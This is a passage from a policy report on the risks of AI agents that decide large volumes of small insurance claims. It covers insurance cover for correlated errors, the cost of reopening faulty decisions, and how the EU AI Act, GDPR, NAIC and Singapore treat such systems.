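An organisation can also try to pass the remaining loss to its own insurer, but some insurers have been trying to avoid covering such losses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

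Other insurers sell cover for this risk. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The insurer needs a trustworthy measurement of accuracy to price such a policy, and the customer needs a later one to claim on it. An organisation that has never measured its agent's error rate would struggle to buy the policy or claim on it. The policy also doesn't cover the errors expected from the start. An agent that decides two million claims a year with 95% accuracy makes 100,000 wrong decisions.

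The difference between unrelated and correlated errors helps explain both the exclusions and the new policies. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error, can set a premium if the errors are unrelated. If all the companies use one model and fail together, the insurer could owe $1 billion in one year. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

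Insurers can respond by limiting each payout or the number of customers they insure who rely on the same model. Either limit makes the risk easier to price by covering less of it. But organisations are then left uninsured against the same fault repeated across a large caseload, which is the risk they have most reason to fear.

### Reopening a class of decisions

When an organisation discovers such a fault, it has to pay the people who complained and also find everyone else the fault affected.

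Suppose an update in March makes an insurer's agent misread the rule on damaged pushchairs, and nobody notices until the end of May. In those three months it refuses 3,000 pushchair claims, 2,000 of them wrongly. If the log records the item type and agent version, staff can list the 3,000 refusals in minutes. Deciding them again at ten minutes each would take 500 hours and cost $20,000. If the log records neither, the insurer may have to reopen all 50,000 refusals from those months, at a cost of about $333,000.

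The insurer could skip the review and pay everyone. That would cost $540,000, including $180,000 to customers whose claims it had correctly refused, so the $20,000 review is well worth doing here. Reviewing a $180 claim costs about $6.67, so paying everyone is cheaper only when fewer than about 4% of the refusals were correct. Paying everyone may also be the fairest choice if the insurer has deleted the photographs and can no longer decide the claims properly. To avoid that, the insurer should keep its files for at least as long as a fault might go unnoticed.

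The people who redo the claims need a corrected rule and shouldn't have learned the old one from the agent's past decisions. The insurer can use a corrected agent to sort the files, but people should check a sample from both its payments and its refusals.

If the insurer wrote to the 3,000 customers inviting them to claim again and only 40% replied, as in Robodebt's 2015 pilots, about 1,200 of the 2,000 people it had wrongly refused would get nothing. Paying them directly would avoid this, and the insurer usually has their bank or card details already. It would also have to waive its deadlines for appeals, since the customers had no way of knowing about the fault.

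Liability insurance can discourage an organisation from admitting a mistake and repaying customers. Policies commonly forbid the policyholder to admit fault or make voluntary payments without the insurer's consent, so an organisation that repays customers promptly instead of waiting to be sued could lose its cover. It should agree with its insurer how to handle such cases before anything goes wrong.

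Some decisions can't be reversed even when an organisation wants to. If screening software wrongly rejected 500 applicants for one job, somebody else now has that job. At most one of the 500 would have got it, and the employer can't tell which one, if any. It can offer them all a fair chance at the next vacancy or pay each for the lost chance, but neither restores their chance at the original job.

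A reversed decision may also remain in other records. The air-conditioning firm that lost its contract because of a misleading summary would still be on the list of suppliers to avoid, and a traveller whose refused claim led to a fraud flag might pay more for her next policy. Someone has to find and correct each of these records, including any that the organisation has sent to other companies.

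## What do regulators require of systems classed as low-risk?

An organisation can reopen a class of faulty decisions only if it kept records of them, and the laws that require good records mostly don't cover small decisions. AI regulation is usually risk-based, meaning that the duties grow with the harm a system could do. Regulators tend to judge that harm by the system's purpose, or by what one decision can do to one person. An agent that decides insurance claims for suitcases looks harmless on either measure, so the insurer largely chooses what to log and how many claims to check.

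### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts its heaviest duties on systems it calls high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses by purpose. For public bodies, the list covers AI that assesses whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or that grants, reduces, withdraws or reclaims them. For insurers, it covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health insurance, so an AI system that rejects a traveller's claim for a lost suitcase is not high-risk.

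Four articles matter most to an auditor. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 86 lets people harmed by certain decisions obtain a clear explanation of the part the AI played.

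The legal minimum of six months is a short time to keep logs. Michigan's automated fraud findings went on for nearly two years and Robodebt for more than four, so an agency that kept only the minimum would have lost most of the logs it needed to correct its mistakes. Awareness of automation bias also seems to be a weak protection, since trained physicians still followed planted errors.

The logging and oversight duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until someone changes their design significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

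Article 6(3) exempts even a listed use from the duties if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task, tidies up work a person has finished, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make. Sorting incoming documents into categories would normally qualify. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting which benefit applicants are likely to cheat, is never exempt. The developer decides whether its system qualifies and has to document its reasoning, but regulators can overrule the decision and fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

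The exemption for preparatory work is the one most likely to cause trouble. An agent that summarises benefit files only prepares for an official's decision, but if the summary leaves out a relevant fact, the official won't know to ask about it. The Act says that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. A developer can hardly know whether the agent's summaries do that without studying what officials decide after reading them.

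Robodebt might have fallen outside the Act altogether. The Act lists reclaiming benefits as a high-risk use, but its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and averaging someone's income is such a rule.

The number of decisions a system makes can affect its class only indirectly, when the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III. The Commission must then take into account how widely the AI is used and how many people it could harm. It could add claims handling to the list this way.

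### Three agents under the Act

Project Nemo runs in Australia, so the EU AI Act doesn't govern it. If Allianz used it for spoiled food claims in Germany, it still wouldn't be high-risk. The software that already pays almost half of Allianz's German pet claims without human involvement isn't high-risk either. Allianz promises that a person makes the final decision in Nemo, but this is company policy, which it could change. In August 2025 the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, tried to narrow this gap with an opinion that insurers are already expected under existing insurance law to keep records and oversee AI that isn't high-risk, in proportion to the risk. The opinion guides national supervisors and leaves insurers considerable room to decide what is proportionate.

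An agent that negotiates a $9,000 air-conditioning contract isn't on the list either, but its developer must ensure that any person it bargains with knows it is an AI. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a company that overpays its suppliers by 1% suffers only a financial loss.

The memo-writing agent is harder to classify because its risk class depends on what the memo is about. A comparison of suppliers carries no special duties. If a manager asks the same agent which employees to promote, that use is listed as high-risk in Annex III, and a company that puts a general tool to a high-risk use can take on the developer's duties as well as its own. A company could do this by accident, because a single request can change the agent's class without any change to the software.

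### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly agrees. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

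Decisions about small sums are not exempt. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a decision can have a legal effect if it changes someone's rights under a contract. Refusing an insurance claim plausibly does this.

An organisation might avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender had decided to refuse the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, a forecast like nH Predict's could count as the decision if staff had to keep within 1% of it. The ruling concerned two separate companies. Within one company, whether Article 22 applies depends on whether the reviewer has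 the authority to change the result and really considers the case. Real consideration would be difficult to show if reviewers spent 72 seconds on each file.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing only €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula alone isn't enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result may help. This is close to the test of changing one fact and running the case again, and an organisation that can't run that test may struggle to give an honest explanation.

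Like appeals, these rights won't expose overpayments, and an air-conditioning company can't invoke Article 22 at all, because the GDPR protects people.

Britain has loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make significant automated decisions in most circumstances, provided they tell people, allow them to respond, and offer human review. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health records, so a British travel insurer can automate luggage claims more freely than injury claims. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so having an employee approve decisions without considering them shouldn't exempt the insurer from the safeguards.

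### The American questionnaire

In the United States, each state supervises its own insurers, and the states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Their main new instrument is NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, which contains four optional questionnaires that an examiner can send to an insurer. The questionnaires cover how many AI systems the insurer uses and for what, how it governs them, how its high-risk models work, and what data goes into them. The supplement is not a new law, a certification or a rating system, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* points out.

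Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026. Some added its questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them separately. According to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, examiners were to concentrate on systems that could seriously harm consumers or finances and give less attention to low-risk back-office ones.

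The September draft, version 5.0, sorts systems by financial materiality and by "direct consumer impact". It defines materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner would view the insurer's financial position differently. The regulator can set that amount or accept the insurer's own figure with an explanation. Direct consumer impact includes refusing or settling claims, whether the AI makes the decision or only advises the person who does.

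Suppose the travel insurer sets its threshold at $5 million. If its agent wrongly refuses 20,000 claims of $180, the total is $3.6 million, which is below the threshold. The insurer also keeps that money, which makes its finances look slightly better, so a financial test will rarely catch wrong refusals.

The consumer test is much better, because the claims agent would appear in the insurer's answers however small the claims it handles. But the detailed questions about a model, such as how the insurer tests its accuracy and when it last did so, are in the questionnaire for high-risk models. Under the draft, the insurer sets the criteria for that category and should take materiality into account, so an insurer that considers $180 claims low-risk could leave its agent out. An examiner can challenge that classification by requesting the full list of models and the risk assessment behind it,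 but would first need to suspect a problem.

The general questions on governance partly make up for this. They cover whether a system handles high volumes of transactions, how the insurer finds and fixes errors, whether it cut staff when it introduced the AI, and how it assesses reversibility. These are good questions for this kind of agent, but none requires an error rate, and an insurer could answer them all in prose without redoing a single claim. The contract negotiator would be covered only if its financial effect was material, and the memo writer probably not at all, because the draft's consumer test barely applies to internal analytics.

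Insurers and regulators have both sought to change these boundaries. In a December 2025 letter, the American Council of Life Insurers asked for a "targeted, streamlined, outcome-focused framework" that avoided unnecessary complexity and protected confidentiality (NAIC, 2025). Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that other trade groups criticised the pilot before it began. At a December 2025 meeting, regulators declined to exclude systems that influence decisions without making them (NAIC, 2025). That was a sound choice, because a forecast or a label can strongly influence a decision. By July 2026 they had also decided that the wording on materiality needed tightening (NAIC, 2026). Version 5.0 clarified the definition but still let the insurer propose the figure. According to the summary of changes in NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, the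 draft also leaves the choice of which insurers to question to existing examination handbooks.

The regulators planned to consider adopting version 7.0 at their autumn meeting, which NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) lists for November 14–17 in Dallas. It isn't clear whether they adopted it.

Some American proposals are stricter. A model law from a group of state legislators who work on insurance would require a qualified person to check the accuracy of any AI output before making a decision, and would require the insurer to record what that person did. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* reports that several trade associations objected. If such a rule covered only the travel insurer's 200,000 refusals, five-minute reviews would cost about $667,000 a year. That is affordable, but the Cigna dispute suggests that a recorded approval may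 prove little. Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has instead proposed continuing tests of AI used in underwriting and claims, along with ways to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, December 4, 2026). For high-volume claims, repeated testing is likely to find more problems than having a person sign every file.

### What would count as evidence

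A company can answer a questionnaire with many documents without showing that its AI governance works. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best spent much of his August presentation to the regulators on this problem. According to the NAIC minutes, he said that two companies can have the same policy but govern their AI very differently in practice.

He wanted to see how a company responded to what its monitoring found, such as whether it changed a threshold, restricted the model's use or added human review when results worsened. He considered a dashboard weak evidence if it never led to any changes. For systems that write text, he would ask whether the company retests them after the vendor updates the model. For agents, he wanted more concrete proof, including tested permissions, logs good enough to reconstruct actions, and a way to stop the system and return it to a safe state.

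This is a better standard than merely having a policy, and an insurer could meet much of it cheaply. But it can favour a company that changes a threshold every month, perhaps in response to noise in small samples, over one whose agent works well and may have no changes to show. Imsirovic's evidence would establish that the controls operate, but someone would still have to decide some of the cases again to check whether the decisions are right.

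Imsirovic gave five factors that should determine how much governance a system needs: the importance of the decision, how much the system does on its own, whether the company can explain its results, how quickly it can change, and how far the company depends on a vendor. He argued that agents are not always riskier than older predictive models. An agent that makes narrowly defined changes to policies may need less oversight than one that pays claims, which he put in the group needing the most governance.

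The number of decisions isn't among the five. He came closer to it when he discussed shared dependency, warning that a weakness at one provider could affect many insurers at once even though each sees only its own exposure. One regulator, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada, asked whether insurers consider how a failure would affect the whole enterprise. He contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, which he regarded as fundamentally correctable, with an agent that irreversibly deletes the company's claims records. Deleting the records is worse for the insurer, but staff can correct the chatbot only if they learn what it said. If it has said the same thing to 50,000 customers, most of those answers will probably go uncorrected.

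The presentation did not change AM Best's rating criteria, so an insurer that ignores it faces no direct penalty. Imsirovic said that most AI agents in insurance were still in early pilots, often in lower-stakes roles such as answering common questions. Regulators therefore have some time to set a standard before agents decide most small claims.

### Singapore starts from the action

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It focuses on what an agent can do, whereas the EU looks at what a system is for. The relevant factors are which data the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, give each agent an identity so that its actions are traceable, and test and monitor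 it after launch.

Unlike the EU's list, this approach covers the contract negotiator, because the agent can commit the company to pay. It would also detect the change if someone gave the memo writer permission to email suppliers.

The framework recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and gives payments as an example. If an insurer applied this literally to two million claims, it would again bear the cost of reading every file. A sensible insurer would probably approve a class of payments in advance, with a cap, and require individual approval only for unusual ones. The framework also tells organisations to check whether their human oversight works, which most rules requiring a reviewer don't. But it is voluntary, so an insurer can choose not to follow it.

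### Where should the threshold be?

The case for proportionality is mainly that examiners and insurers have limited time. Allianz's register listed more than 900 uses of AI. If an examiner spent two days on each, Allianz alone would occupy about eight examiners for a year, mostly on tools that sort email or draft marketing copy. The same duties would burden a small insurer more, and it might give up a useful agent or buy one from a large vendor because the vendor supplies the paperwork. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, rules that discourage its use leave customers worse off.

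Those are good reasons to have a threshold, but they don't justify basing it on the size of a single decision. A regulator could instead use the number of decisions a system makes in a year or their total value. The table applies three invented thresholds to four invented systems.

| System | Over $10,000 per decision? | Over 100,000 decisions a year? | Over $10 million a year in total? |
|---|---|---|---|
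| One insurer's agent decides 2,000,000 claims of $180 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A council's agent decides 300 home-care applications worth $20,000 each | Yes | No | No |
| 50 insurers use the same agent, each for 40,000 claims of $180 | No | No | No |
| A company's agent routes 5,000,000 emails and pays nothing | No | Yes | No |

A threshold per decision misses the travel insurer, whose agent could make the same mistake thousands of times. A threshold on volume covers the insurer, but it also covers an email sorter that hardly anyone needs to examine, and it misses the council, where one error could leave a disabled person without care. A threshold on total value excludes the email sorter but still misses the council. None of the three covers the 50 insurers, although together they decide as many claims as the single large one and a fault in their shared agent would affect them all. To detect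 that risk, a regulator would have to add up decisions across organisations using the same vendor or model.

Companies could also game a volume threshold. An insurer could register separate agents for suitcases, cameras and pushchairs and keep each under 100,000 decisions, even if all of them ran on one model with nearly identical instructions. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat systems that share a likely cause of error as a single system.

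The value of an agent's decisions is easier to use as a threshold than their expected harm, which is the number of decisions multiplied by the error rate and the harm an error does. An organisation that has never checked its agent doesn't know the error rate, and could escape the duty to check by assuming a low one. Following Christiano's reasoning about delay, a regulator could base the threshold on the value decided between one independent check and the next, so that an insurer could lower its exposure by checking more often. This would still undervalue harm that money doesn't measure, and it would need a minimum standard for checks, or insurers would run quick and useless ones.

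Regulators could use more than one threshold, keeping the full set of high-risk duties for decisions that can seriously harm one person and putting a lighter duty on large classes of small decisions. For the travel insurer, checking a random sample of 3,000 claims a year would cost half a cent for each claim its agent decides, so cost is a weak reason to exempt the whole class. The shortage of examiners also becomes a weaker reason, because an examiner could read one measured error rate and the method behind it faster than a description of the insurer's governance programme. She would still have to ask who counted the errors, as the Veterans' Board and Virginia's food assistance reviews showed.
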